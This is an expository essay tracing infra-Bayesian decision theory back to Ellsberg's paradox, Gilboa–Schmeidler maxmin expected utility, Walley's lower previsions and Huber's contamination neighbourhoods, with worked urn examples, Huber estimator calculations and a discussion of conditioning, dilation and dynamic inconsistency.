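# Imprecise Probability and Maxmin Expected Utility as Precursors of Infra-Bayesianism

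## Ellsberg's urn and choosing by the worst expected value

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making for AI agents, in 2020. It addresses a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning, in which an agent assigns probabilities to exact hypotheses about its environment and updates them on evidence. The usual guarantees assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its world cannot meet that condition. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other agents just as complicated, so no hypothesis the agent can compute describes all of it. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. Such a hypothesis can specify one property of the environment, such as every second bit of a signal being 0, and leave the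 rest open. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected value across the distributions in the set.

Economists and statisticians had worked with such sets, and with this way of choosing, for decades. Their starting point was expected utility. An act is an option described by the payoff it gives in each possible state of the world. Payoffs here are in units of utility, so attitudes to money play no part. The agent has a prior, the probability distribution it holds before seeing any evidence. It multiplies each of an act's payoffs by the probability of the corresponding state, adds up the results to get the act's expected payoff, and picks the act with the highest expected payoff. A bet that pays 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0 has an expected payoff of 1/3. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey seven postulates behaves as though they had a prior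 and maximised expected utility.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, to which numerical probabilities apply, from a deeper uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity, in which the agent has no grounds to assign one definite probability. Savage's theorem seemed to eliminate the second category, because an observer can infer probabilities from a person's bets if those bets are orderly enough.

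### Four bets that fit no distribution

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described choices that many reasonable people make deliberately and from which no observer can infer probabilities, even roughly. His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you aren't told. Someone will draw one ball. You first choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, then between a bet that wins on black or yellow and a bet that wins on red or yellow.

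People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black-or-yellow to a bet on red-or-yellow. Suppose they based both choices on a single prior, with probabilities r, b and y for the three colours. Preferring red to black means r > b. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r and contradicts the first inequality, so no single prior is consistent with both preferences.

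Under Savage's "sure-thing principle", a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. In the choice between red and black, both bets pay 0 on yellow; in the other choice, both pay 1. People who choose as Ellsberg described let this shared payoff affect their choice because adding yellow to black turns an unknown chance into a known one, 60 in 90, while adding yellow to red turns a known chance into an unknown one.

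Ellsberg cared more about reflective choices than quick ones. He tried the bets on leading decision theorists of the day, including Paul Samuelson, whose choices followed the axioms, and Savage, whose choices violated them.

How often people choose this way depends much on how they are asked. *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) collects 40 experiments on Ellsberg's urns, in which the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6%. Some of those subjects may have been indifferent and used the known number of balls only to break the tie. In the experiments that tested for a strict preference, the average was 51.2%.

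Their own experiment controlled for both suspicion and indifference. Subjects hammered nails into a board before learning its purpose. The board became the back of a machine in which rubber balls bounced down into bins, and the counts in the bins set the numbers of yellow and blue marbles in an urn of 30. Not even the experimenters could know the mix in advance. In one version 9 marbles were green, so anyone who treated yellow and blue alike would expect 10.5 of each and bet on one of those colours instead of green. A bet on green therefore showed aversion to ambiguity rather than indifference. Each subject made one choice, and about 40% avoided the ambiguous colour, while roughly 25% made an ambiguity-seeking choice.

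The machine matters because suspicion might explain the choices Ellsberg predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people choose this way because they suspect the person offering the bet has some advantage over them. They would then be ordinary expected-utility maximisers who distrust the experimenter. Oechssler and Roomets found much the same rate of aversion with the machine as in a control test where a person was responsible for the mix, so suspicion is unlikely to be the main cause. The pattern is common but far from universal. For anyone designing an agent, its frequency matters less than whether choosing this way is coherent, and judging that requires a rule.

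### The credal set and its lower expectations

Let t be the probability of drawing black. Red has probability 1/3 and yellow has probability 2/3 − t, where t can be anything from 0 to 2/3. A Bayesian picks one t or averages over several, which for a single draw is equivalent to picking their average. An agent can instead keep every possible t. The distributions (1/3, t, 2/3 − t) then form a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the agent treats as possible. This set is closed because it includes the endpoints t = 0 and t = 2/3, and convex because every weighted average of two members is also a member.

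The lower expectation of an act is its smallest expected payoff over all distributions in the set.

| Bet | Pays on red | Pays on black | Pays on yellow | Expected payoff | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | t | 0 |
| Black-or-yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red-or-yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − t | 1/3 |

Maxmin expected utility is the rule of choosing the act with the highest lower expectation. It ranks red (1/3) above black (0) and black-or-yellow (2/3) above red-or-yellow (1/3), which is Ellsberg's pattern. The contradiction disappears because the worst distribution differs between bets. It is t = 0 for black and t = 2/3 for red-or-yellow.

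Maxmin expected utility differs from a cruder rule that looks only at the worst payoff. All four bets can pay 0, so the cruder rule ranks them equally and ignores the knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red. Maxmin expected utility uses that knowledge to restrict the set of probability distributions, so the agent is cautious only about the proportions it does not know.

### Which preferences the rule amounts to

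Reproducing the choices from one urn is only weak support for the rule. The rule gained its standing from a theorem by two economists, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal publication 1989), they started from preferences alone, with no probabilities given, and asked which conditions on those preferences are equivalent to the rule.

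Their conditions rely on mixing acts. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, an even chance of what either act would give in that state. Measured in utility, its payoff is the average of the two payoffs, state by state. There are six axioms:

- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Certainty-independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same thing in every state. The converse holds too.
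- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent between all acts.

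In the published version, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a preference satisfies the axioms other than non-degeneracy exactly when it ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some non-empty, closed, convex set C of probability distributions. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and C is also unique if non-degeneracy holds. So an observer who cannot recover a single prior from Ellsberg's choices can still recover a set of priors, given enough other choices.

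Most of the axioms are familiar from the standard theory. The exceptions are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence, and the urn illustrates the purpose of each.

The uncertainty aversion axiom lets the agent value hedging. A bet on black has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet on yellow. Their even mixture pays 1/2 if the ball is black or yellow, so its expected payoff is t/2 + (2/3 − t)/2 = 1/3 for every t. Its lower expectation is therefore also 1/3. The mixture is a hedge because any change in t that lowers the expected payoff of one bet raises that of the other by the same amount.

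Certainty-independence weakens the standard independence axiom, which requires that mixing two acts with any third act leave the preference between them unchanged. The agent violates the standard axiom because mixing can provide a hedge. It prefers red to black, but suppose each is mixed half-and-half with yellow. The mixture of red and yellow has expected payoff 1/6 + (2/3 − t)/2, which falls to 1/6 at t = 2/3, while the mixture of black and yellow is worth 1/3, as before. The preference reverses because yellow hedges black but not red. A constant act cannot hedge either bet. Mixing each bet half-and-half with a sure payoff of 1/2 gives 5/12 for red and 1/4 for black, so the agent still prefers red. If independence held for all acts, C would contain only one distribution and the theory would reduce to expected utility.

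Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, attacked this point in 1961. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet you take. Under plan A, you bet on red if it lands heads and on black-or-yellow if it lands tails. Under plan B, you bet on black if it lands heads and on red-or-yellow if it lands tails. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences likes plan A's bet better however the coin lands, so it seems they should prefer plan A. But the two plans are the same lottery, because each wins with probability 1/2 whatever colour is drawn.

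Maxmin expected utility correctly gives both plans the value 1/2. Its defender has to reject Raiffa's "surely" and accept that an act can be better on heads and better on tails without being better before the toss. This is a serious drawback, and it grows once an agent has to make plans and then see how the coin fell. Ellsberg records Raiffa's conclusion that people need more drill in the Savage axioms. Defenders of maxmin can reply that the coin is a hedge, and that a person who has one has less ambiguity to fear than a person who does not. With this in mind, Oechssler and Roomets assigned the ambiguous colour themselves in their experiment, since a subject free to choose between yellow and blue could toss a coin in their head and escape the ambiguity.

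### The rule as a functional

The proof of the theorem passes through a second description of the rule, which is often easier to work with than the set. Write I(f) for the value that the agent gives to an act f, with payoffs in utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that their axioms give I four properties, besides assigning the value 1 to a sure payoff of 1:

- It is monotone: raising payoffs never lowers the value.
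- It is superadditive: I(f + g) is at least I(f) + I(g). The bets on black and yellow are worth 0 + 0 apart and 2/3 together.
- It is positively homogeneous: doubling every payoff doubles the value.
- It is additive in constants: adding a sure payoff c to an act adds exactly c to its value.

An ordinary expectation has all of these properties and satisfies superadditivity with equality. The worst-case expectation over a set of priors differs only in that the inequality can be strict.

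A geometric argument recovers the set C from the functional I. For any act g, the acts worth at least as much as g form a convex region, because I is superadditive and homogeneous. A flat boundary can therefore touch the region at g without cutting into it. This boundary corresponds to a linear function of payoffs, which, given monotonicity and the right scaling, is the expectation under some probability distribution. Under that distribution, the expected payoff is exactly I(g) for g and at least I(f) for every other act f. Taking one such distribution for each g and closing the collection under averages and limits gives C. In the urn, the distribution for red-or-yellow is t = 2/3, and the one for black is t = 0.

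This is also why requiring C to be closed and convex loses no generality. Adding averages of distributions already in C never changes the minimum expected value. In the urn example, the two endpoints of t alone give every act the same value as the full range.

Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the set C in two ways. It can extend the Bayesian prior by describing the beliefs of an agent who has not settled on one distribution. It can also be the set of distributions that a statistical problem leaves open, in which case the theorem supports the minimax criterion that Abraham Wald proposed for statistics in 1950. The mathematics is the same in both interpretations, but the set comes from a different source in each, and it is a claim about the world only in Wald's.

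### Other rules for the same urn

An agent with a set of distributions can consider more than the worst one. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighting the best expected payoff by α and the worst by 1 − α, which gives maxmin when α = 0. On the urn, a bet on red is worth 1/3, black 2α/3, black-or-yellow 2/3, and red-or-yellow 1/3 + 2α/3. Any α below 1/2 therefore produces Ellsberg's pattern, while any α above 1/2 produces the reverse, which a minority of people choose.

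The extra freedom makes Hurwicz's rule violate uncertainty aversion, even when the agent is mostly pessimistic. In an urn where the proportions of all three colours are unknown, a bet on black has a best expected payoff of 1 and a worst of 0, so its value is α. A bet on yellow has the same value. An even mixture of the two bets has a best expected payoff of 1/2 and a worst of 0, so its value is α/2. For every α above 0, the agent therefore prefers either bet to the mixture, even though it rates the two bets equally.

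In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley instead let the agent have no preference between some acts. Under his unanimity rule, one act is at least as good as another only if its expected payoff is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The expected payoff is 1/3 for red and t for black. Since t is above 1/3 under some distributions and below it under others, the rule leaves the two bets unranked. It also leaves black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for telling unranked acts from tied ones, which is whether a small improvement to one act makes it preferred. Red and black are not tied, because raising the payoff of the red bet by a hundredth still leaves them unranked.

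The statistician Peter Walley used the same kind of comparison to choose from a menu. An act is maximal if no other act on the menu has a higher expected payoff under every distribution. If the menu contains only red and black, both are maximal and the agent may take either. If a sure payoff of 0.4 is added, red is no longer maximal, because its expected payoff is 1/3 under every distribution. Black is still maximal, because t might be larger than 0.4. A maxmin choice is always maximal, since any act that beat it under every distribution in the set would also have a higher minimum. Maximality therefore permits Ellsberg's choices but doesn't predict them, because it also permits the reverse.

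An agent that has to act needs a way to complete the unanimity ranking. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows that maxmin is one such way and identifies the assumptions it requires. The paper gives the agent two preference relations. One contains the preferences that the agent could convince others are right, and it may be incomplete but satisfies full independence. The other contains the choices that nobody could convince the agent are wrong, and it has to be complete but satisfies only certainty-independence.

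Two conditions link the two preference relations. Under Consistency, any preference the agent can justify to others is also one it holds in practice. Under Caution, if the agent cannot justify ranking an uncertain act at least as high as a constant act, then in practice it ranks the constant act at least as high as the uncertain one. The background axioms and these two conditions all hold exactly when a single set C represents both relations. The agent can then justify ranking one act at least as high as another when every distribution in C gives it at least as much expected utility, and it makes its actual choices by maxmin over C.

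The bet on black shows why. Its expected payoff is at least 0 under every distribution, so by Consistency it is worth at least 0. A sure payoff of 0.01 is better than the bet at t = 0, so the agent cannot justify holding the bet at least as good as 0.01, and Caution favours the sure payoff. The same holds for every positive amount, so the bet is worth exactly 0, its lower expectation. The argument applies to any other bet, and uncertainty aversion, assumed as an axiom in the 1989 theorem, is derived here.

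Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency, and most of the objection that maxmin is too pessimistic can be directed at Caution. Without it, Consistency still allows maxmin choice, but over a set of priors that may be smaller than the set the evidence leaves open. Any interval of t that extends to both sides of 1/3 yields Ellsberg's pattern, so the full range is not needed.

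In the summary of his paper, Ellsberg writes that people act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst". His own rule averages an act's expected payoff under a best-guess distribution with its lower expectation, weighting the guess by the agent's confidence in it. With t = 1/3 as the guess and a confidence of one half, a bet on black is worth 1/6 and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/2. These are also the lower expectations when t ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, so his agent is a maxmin agent with a narrower set of distributions.

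## Writing down the set of distributions

In the urn problem, the known number of red balls gives the agent its credal set. In most problems, the agent has no such count. It usually has a few rough judgements, or a model it only partly trusts, and must turn these into a set before it can use maxmin to rank its options. The statistician Peter Walley built the set from prices for bets. Peter Huber, a founder of robust statistics, started from a model and added an allowance for error. Infra-Bayesianism builds the set from partial descriptions of the environment, and Huber's set is a simple case of this method.

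### Prices for bets

Bruno de Finetti, a pioneer of subjective probability, asked an agent to name a fair price for every act, at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell. An agent with a single prior can do this, because the fair price is the expected payoff. In a 1991 book, Walley let the buying and selling prices differ. The lower prevision of an act is the highest price the agent is disposed to pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which it is disposed to sell. For a bet on black in Ellsberg's urn, the lower prevision is 0 and the upper is 2/3. At prices in between, the agent may decline both sides of the bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent with a single prior always finds at least one side acceptable, because if buying at some price has expected value e, selling at that price has expected value −e.

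An agent's buying prices can conflict. Suppose it pays 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if A happens, and 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if A does not happen. It spends 1.1 and gets back 1 either way, so it is certain to lose 0.1. Walley's minimum requirement, avoiding sure loss, is that no combination of purchases at the stated prices loses money in every state. Equivalently, at least one distribution must give each act an expected payoff no lower than its price. Here A would need a probability of at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible.

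Coherence is a stronger condition than avoiding sure loss. Suppose the agent would pay 0.3 for a bet on A and 0.2 for a bet on B, where A and B cannot both happen, but only 0.4 for a bet on A-or-B. It faces no sure loss. But the first two bets together are a bet on A-or-B, and the agent would pay 0.5 for the pair, so its price of 0.4 is lower than its other prices imply. Prices are coherent if none of them is too low in this way. Natural extension raises each price to the highest level that the agent's other prices justify, and it also prices acts the agent had not considered.

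Suppose the agent would pay 0.7 for a bet on X and 0.8 for a bet on Y, and doesn't know how X and Y are related. Together the bets pay 2 if both events happen, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. That total minus 1 is never more than the payoff of a single bet on "X and Y", so an agent that would pay 1.5 for the pair should pay at least 0.5 for the single bet. If 0.7 and 0.8 are also its selling prices, it should sell the single bet for anything above 0.7, because "X and Y" cannot be more probable than X. A Bayesian has to pick a single probability for "X and Y" between 0.5 and 0.7, which means assuming a relationship between X and Y without evidence.

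The natural extension of any act is, by a theorem, its lower expectation over the set of all distributions that give each priced act an expected payoff at least equal to its price. Conversely, the lower expectations over any credal set are coherent prices, so coherent lower previsions on all acts correspond one-to-one with credal sets. For prices on all acts, coherence is equivalent to the properties of Gilboa and Schmeidler's functional I. Gilboa and Schmeidler thus reached the same mathematics as Walley, although they started from an agent that can compare any two acts and he started from one that may decline to trade.

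Walley priced acts, not only bets on single events, because bounds on the probabilities of events can lose information. Suppose an agent judges only that rain is at least as likely as snow, with fine weather as the third possibility. It can express this judgement by accepting for free, but not paying for, an act that pays 1 in rain and −1 in snow. If it instead records only the lowest and highest probability of each event, the only constraint left is that snow has a probability of at most 1/2. This allows probabilities of 1/2 for snow, 1/2 for fine weather and 0 for rain, which contradicts the judgement. Walley (1996) later compared lower previsions with Bayesian probabilities and other measures of uncertainty for use in expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the time.

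Credal sets have their own limits, one of which is that they cannot express independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two distributions under which X and Y are independent. Both events have probability 1/3 under the first and 2/3 under the second. The equal-weight average of the two distributions gives "X and Y" a probability of 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. A convex set that contains the two distributions must also contain this average. Including averages never changes a lower expectation, so it doesn't affect a maxmin agent's decision in a single choice.

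The gap between the prices is also not a reliable sign of how much the agent knows, though Walley tentatively suggested it might be. An agent who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses should set both prices near 1/2, and one who knows nothing about the coin might set them at 0 and 1. But the gap is also wide when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about the coin's bias, even though the agent then has plenty of evidence.

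### A model with an allowance for error

Pricing bets suits an agent with a handful of judgements. A scientist more often has a model, such as the normal distribution for measurement errors, and knows it is only roughly right. In 1964 Huber replaced such a model P with the set of all distributions of the form (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can be any distribution. This set is called the contamination neighbourhood of P. A fraction 1 − ε of the observations follow the model, and the remaining fraction ε may come from misread dials, typing errors or anything else.

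Its lower expectation takes one step to derive. Under any member of the set, the expected payoff of an act is (1 − ε) times its expectation under P plus ε times its expectation under Q. Only the second term depends on Q, and it is smallest when Q puts all its probability on the state where the act pays least. So:

lower expectation = (1 − ε) × (the model's expectation) + ε × (the worst payoff)

If ε is 0.1, an act's expected payoff under the model is 0.7, and its worst payoff is 0, then the act's lower expectation is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.63.

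The allowance can change how two acts rank. At ε = 0.05, that act scores 0.665, ahead of a safer act with a model expectation of 0.66 and a worst payoff of 0.5, which scores 0.652. At ε = 0.1, the safer act is ahead, by 0.644 to 0.63. The order switches at about ε = 0.074, but two acts with the same worst payoff keep the model's order at every ε below 1.

Huber studied how to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements. Estimators are usually judged by their asymptotic variance, which is the estimator's variance multiplied by the number of measurements when there are very many of them. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the mean has an asymptotic variance of 1, the lowest possible. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) shows that under contamination this becomes (1 − ε) + ε Var(Q). If 1% of the errors have a standard deviation of 100, that is about 101. Q is arbitrary,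 so the worst-case variance is infinite. The median is much less sensitive to stray values, but its asymptotic variance is 1.57 without contamination.

Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (Donoho and Montanari, 2015) describes the problem as a game in which the statistician picks an estimator, nature picks Q, and the statistician's loss is the variance. Huber restricted Q to distributions symmetric about the true value. The solution minimises the sum of penalties on the distances between the estimate and the measurements. Each penalty grows with the square of the distance up to a cut-off k, and linearly beyond it. The estimate would be the mean if the penalty were quadratic at every distance, and the median if it were linear at every distance.

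This shape arises because one distribution in the neighbourhood is least favourable, meaning that its observations carry the least information about the true value. It is normal in the middle and has exponential tails beyond k, which are much lighter than Huber had expected. His estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for this distribution. The cut-off k solves 2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability.

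| Contamination ε | Cut-off k | Worst-case variance | Variance on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.95 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 1.08 |

Allowing for 10% contamination therefore raises the variance by about 8% if the data turn out to be clean, but it also keeps the variance from exceeding 1.49. This is similar in structure to maxmin expected utility, though not strictly an instance of it, because asymptotic variance is not an expected payoff. *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) gives a formula that splits the worst-case variance into a term for the variance under the model and a term for the greatest influence a stray observation can have.

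For example, the measurements 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30, with a known standard deviation of 1, have a mean of 14. The R script *huber.R* starts with the median as its estimate, moves any value more than k standard deviations from the estimate to exactly that distance, takes the average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. With k = 1.14, the first round moves 30 to 11.14 and gives 10.23, and the estimate settles at 10.33. If the last measurement were 3,000, the mean would be 608, but Huber's estimate would still be 10.33. With k = 1.95, the cut-off for 1% contamination, the estimate is 10.49, because a statistician who expects fewer gross errors lets each one count for more.

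Symmetry is a strong assumption. If the bad measurements all err in the same direction, they bias the estimate, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Loh shows that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts along with the data. At ε = 0.1 this bias is 0.14 standard deviations, however large the sample. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, drop the symmetry assumption and choose estimators by bias and variance together.

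Huber then extended the idea from estimation to testing, with the mathematician Volker Strassen. Suppose a statistician must decide between two hypotheses but knows each only approximately, so each is represented by a set of distributions. In *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, Huber and Strassen (1973) gave a condition under which the test with the best worst-case performance is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between one distribution from each set. The condition uses upper probabilities, the highest probability that a set allows each event. For any events A and B, the upper probability of "A or B" plus that of "A and B" must not exceed the sum of the upper probabilities of A and B.

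Huber's neighbourhood meets the condition. Its upper probability for any possible event A is (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, so mutually exclusive events A and B each receive the full ε, while "A or B" receives it only once. Buja explains that Huber and Strassen worked with the upper probability because it describes such a neighbourhood completely and is easier to analyse than the set itself. Their condition covers all the neighbourhoods in customary use, and Augustin's *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability* reports results that go beyond it. Gilboa and Schmeidler cite Huber and Strassen, whose problem fits the statistical interpretation of C.

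### Partial descriptions of the environment

*An Informal Introduction to Quasi-Bayesian Theory* (Cozman, 1997) presented lower previsions, capacities and robust Bayesian methods to AI researchers as one family of theories about sets of distributions. Huber's set, however, is centred on a complete model, which an agent much smaller than its world may not have.

The infra-Bayesian hypothesis "every other bit is 0", about an endless string of bits, is the set of all distributions under which bits 2, 4, 6 and so on are certain to be 0. This set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set, which infra-Bayesians call a crisp infradistribution. If a winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0, a bet that bit 2 is 0 has a lower expectation of 1, and a bet on either value of bit 1 has a lower expectation of 0.

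The agent can hold several such hypotheses and give them ordinary probabilities. An act's value is then the weighted average of its lower expectations under the hypotheses. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 each to "every other bit is 0" and "all the bits are fair coin flips". A bet that bit 2 is 0 is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The same bet on bit 1 is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the agent instead pooled the two hypotheses into one credal set, without weights, the bets would be worth 1/2 and 0.

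The weighted mixture is itself a credal set. It contains every distribution that can be made by choosing one distribution from each hypothesis and averaging them using the weights. The choice from one hypothesis doesn't restrict the choice from another, so the smallest expected value over the mixture is the weighted average of the smallest expected values over each hypothesis.

Huber's neighbourhood is a mixture of only two hypotheses. One is a single exact model P, with weight 1 − ε, and the other is total ignorance, the set of all distributions, with weight ε. Choosing one distribution from each and averaging gives (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is arbitrary. Huber's ε is, in effect, the prior probability of knowing nothing. An infra-Bayesian prior can have many more hypotheses, and most of them will lie between an exact model and total ignorance. Kosoy suggests obtaining them by starting with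 a prior that favours simple exact hypotheses but requires too much computation, then replacing each hypothesis with a manageable set that contains it.

### The charge of pessimism

Maxmin judges each act by the worst distribution in the set, however the agent arrived at that set, so the agent can end up treating ignorance as if it were hostility. A maxmin agent that knows nothing about the next bit will refuse to pay 0.01 for a bet that pays 1 if the bit is 1. It will also refuse the same bet on 0, although it would buy the two bets together. One critic imagined an agent that understands a physics laboratory except for one kind of particle. The agent might plan as though an enemy controlled the particle, and wreck the laboratory to be safe.

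The size of the set is a further problem because it is often arbitrary. In the earlier example, the better act depended on whether ε was above or below 0.074, and few people have evidence precise enough to tell. A Bayesian's prior may be arbitrary too, but shifting it slightly usually shifts expected payoffs only slightly. With a credal set, a slight shift of the edge can change whether a terrible distribution determines the choice or has no effect on it.

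Part of this objection confuses maxmin with the cruder rule of comparing acts only by their worst payoffs. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 1 without a stroke and 0 with one, and a precautionary day in hospital is worth 0.99 either way. The cruder rule favors the hospital. But if every distribution in your set gives a stroke probability of at most 0.001, the ordinary day's lower expectation is at least 0.999, so maxmin favors the ordinary day. Infra-Bayesian theory also usually keeps payoffs between 0 and 1, in which case Huber's allowance can lower an act's value by at most ε.

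Weighted hypotheses solve another part of the problem. Suppose an agent gives 95% weight to an ordinary description of a gambling game and 5% to "anything could happen, including a meteor". If every act scores 0 under the second hypothesis, each act's value is 0.95 times its score under the first, so the ranking is the same as if the agent had never thought of meteors. Any hypothesis under which every act scores the same leaves the ranking unchanged.

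Hypotheses under which the scores differ still affect the choice, but only in proportion to their weight. For example, an agent might be able to destroy resources to keep them from a possible adversary. Destroying them is worth 0.3 whether or not the adversary exists, while acting normally is worth 1 without an adversary and 0 with one. The agent acts normally as long as it gives "no adversary" a probability above 0.3.

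Kosoy defends the rule mainly by the guarantee it provides. If the true distribution is in the set, an act's true expected payoff cannot be below its lower expectation, because the lower expectation is the minimum over the set. Maxmin picks the act with the highest lower expectation. Choosing by the best case gives no such guarantee, and neither does averaging over exact hypotheses when the truth is not among them, which is the situation infra-Bayesianism is meant for.

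I find no reply here that settles how large the set should be.

A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but its guaranteed minimum is lower, and there may be no minimum at all. Donoho and Montanari studied Huber's method for problems with many unknown quantities. With two observations for each unknown, the worst-case variance is 3.4 at 5% contamination, 13.9 at 15%, and infinite from about 19%. Robust statisticians have a partial answer for when the amount of contamination, ε, is unknown. Ruckdeschel (2010) builds on a proposal that avoids guessing ε by applying worst-case reasoning a second time, choosing the estimator that loses least, in the worst case, compared with one tuned to the true ε.

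Mixing hypotheses doesn't remove the arbitrariness either, because the agent still has to choose the weights. Suppose its only informative hypothesis is that the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6, and it gives weight w to this hypothesis and 1 − w to total ignorance. A bet that costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the bit is 1 is then worth 0.6w − 0.3 to the agent, so it accepts only if w is above 1/2. At w = 0.4 it turns the bet down, even if the bits do favour 1 and the bet would make a large profit over time. A few small bets could reveal that the bits favour 1, provided the agent has a sound way to revise its set after seeing the results.

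## Revising the set after an observation

An agent with a single prior revises it by Bayes' rule, dropping the states that the observation rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The obvious extension to a credal set is to update every distribution in it this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as the standard assumption about updating, and economists call it full Bayesian updating.

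Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and tells the agent only that it is not yellow. Red had probability 1/3 and black had probability t, so red now has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which falls from 1 at t = 0 to 1/3 at t = 2/3. A bet on red therefore has a lower expectation of 1/3, and a bet on black has a lower expectation of 0.

Walley reached the same rule through prices and called it the generalised Bayes rule. A buyer pays x for a bet on red and gets a refund if the ball is yellow. The buyer gains 1 − x on red and loses x on black, so the expected gain is (1 − x)/3 − tx. Its lowest value, at t = 2/3, is the lower expectation, 1/3 − x. Walley's conditional price is the x that makes the lower expectation 0, so here it is 1/3.

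*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives the rule, which is to condition every distribution in the set, from preferences. The agent obeys the maxmin axioms both before and after the observation, and afterwards it ignores what an act would have paid in the excluded states. One more axiom links the earlier preferences to the later ones. It compares an act with a second act that pays the same if a given event happens and a fixed amount y otherwise. If the agent would be indifferent between the first act and a sure payoff of y after learning that the event has happened, it must be indifferent between the second act and y beforehand. Pires proves that, if every prior gives the event a positive probability, this axiom holds exactly when the agent conditions every distribution.

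She concedes that the rule can look extreme, because the agent keeps distributions under which the observation was very unlikely. But she argues that a cautious agent should not reject a distribution until it is sure the distribution is wrong. Kosoy and Appel consider this a mistake. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, conditioning both erases a fiftyfold difference in how well they predicted it.

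Suppose an agent starts in complete ignorance, with a set containing every distribution over a string of bits. After it observes a thousand 1s, the conditioned set still allows any probability for the next bit. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) proposes a rule that avoids this problem by having the agent keep the conditional beliefs it is most confident in and give up the others.

### Dilation

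Conditioning can also make an agent's probabilities less precise, whatever the agent observes. For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and a separate bit is 1 with a probability q that could be anything from 0 to 1. The exclusive-or of the coin and the bit is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. It is 0 with probability 1/2 whatever q is.

Suppose the agent learns that the result is 0. Then the coin landed heads exactly if the bit is 1, so heads has probability q. If the result had been 1, heads would have had probability 1 − q. Either way, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is called dilation. Before hearing the result, the agent would pay up to 0.5 for a bet on heads. Afterwards it would pay nothing, and it knows this in advance.

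Part of the oddity comes from looking only at the interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that the range of probabilities for one proposition leaves out information in the set, and that this matters for dilation. Here the agent has learned that the coin and the bit match, so it would now pay up to 1 for a bet that they do. But this doesn't help it decide about the bet on heads, which it would have accepted before the observation and now refuses.

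### A plan the agent abandons

The same problem arises in the urn. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the ball is yellow, whatever it does. If the ball is not yellow, the agent is told so and then bets on red or black. Planning to bet on black is equivalent to the black-or-yellow bet, worth 2/3, and planning to bet on red is equivalent to the red-or-yellow bet, worth 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black. But after it hears "not yellow" and conditions every distribution, red is worth 1/3 and black is worth 0, so it switches to red.

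This violates dynamic consistency, which requires that, after an observation, an agent still prefers what its earlier plan prescribed for that observation. An agent that foresees the switch values its situation at 1/3, but committing to black would have given it 2/3. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 to avoid being told whether the ball is yellow.

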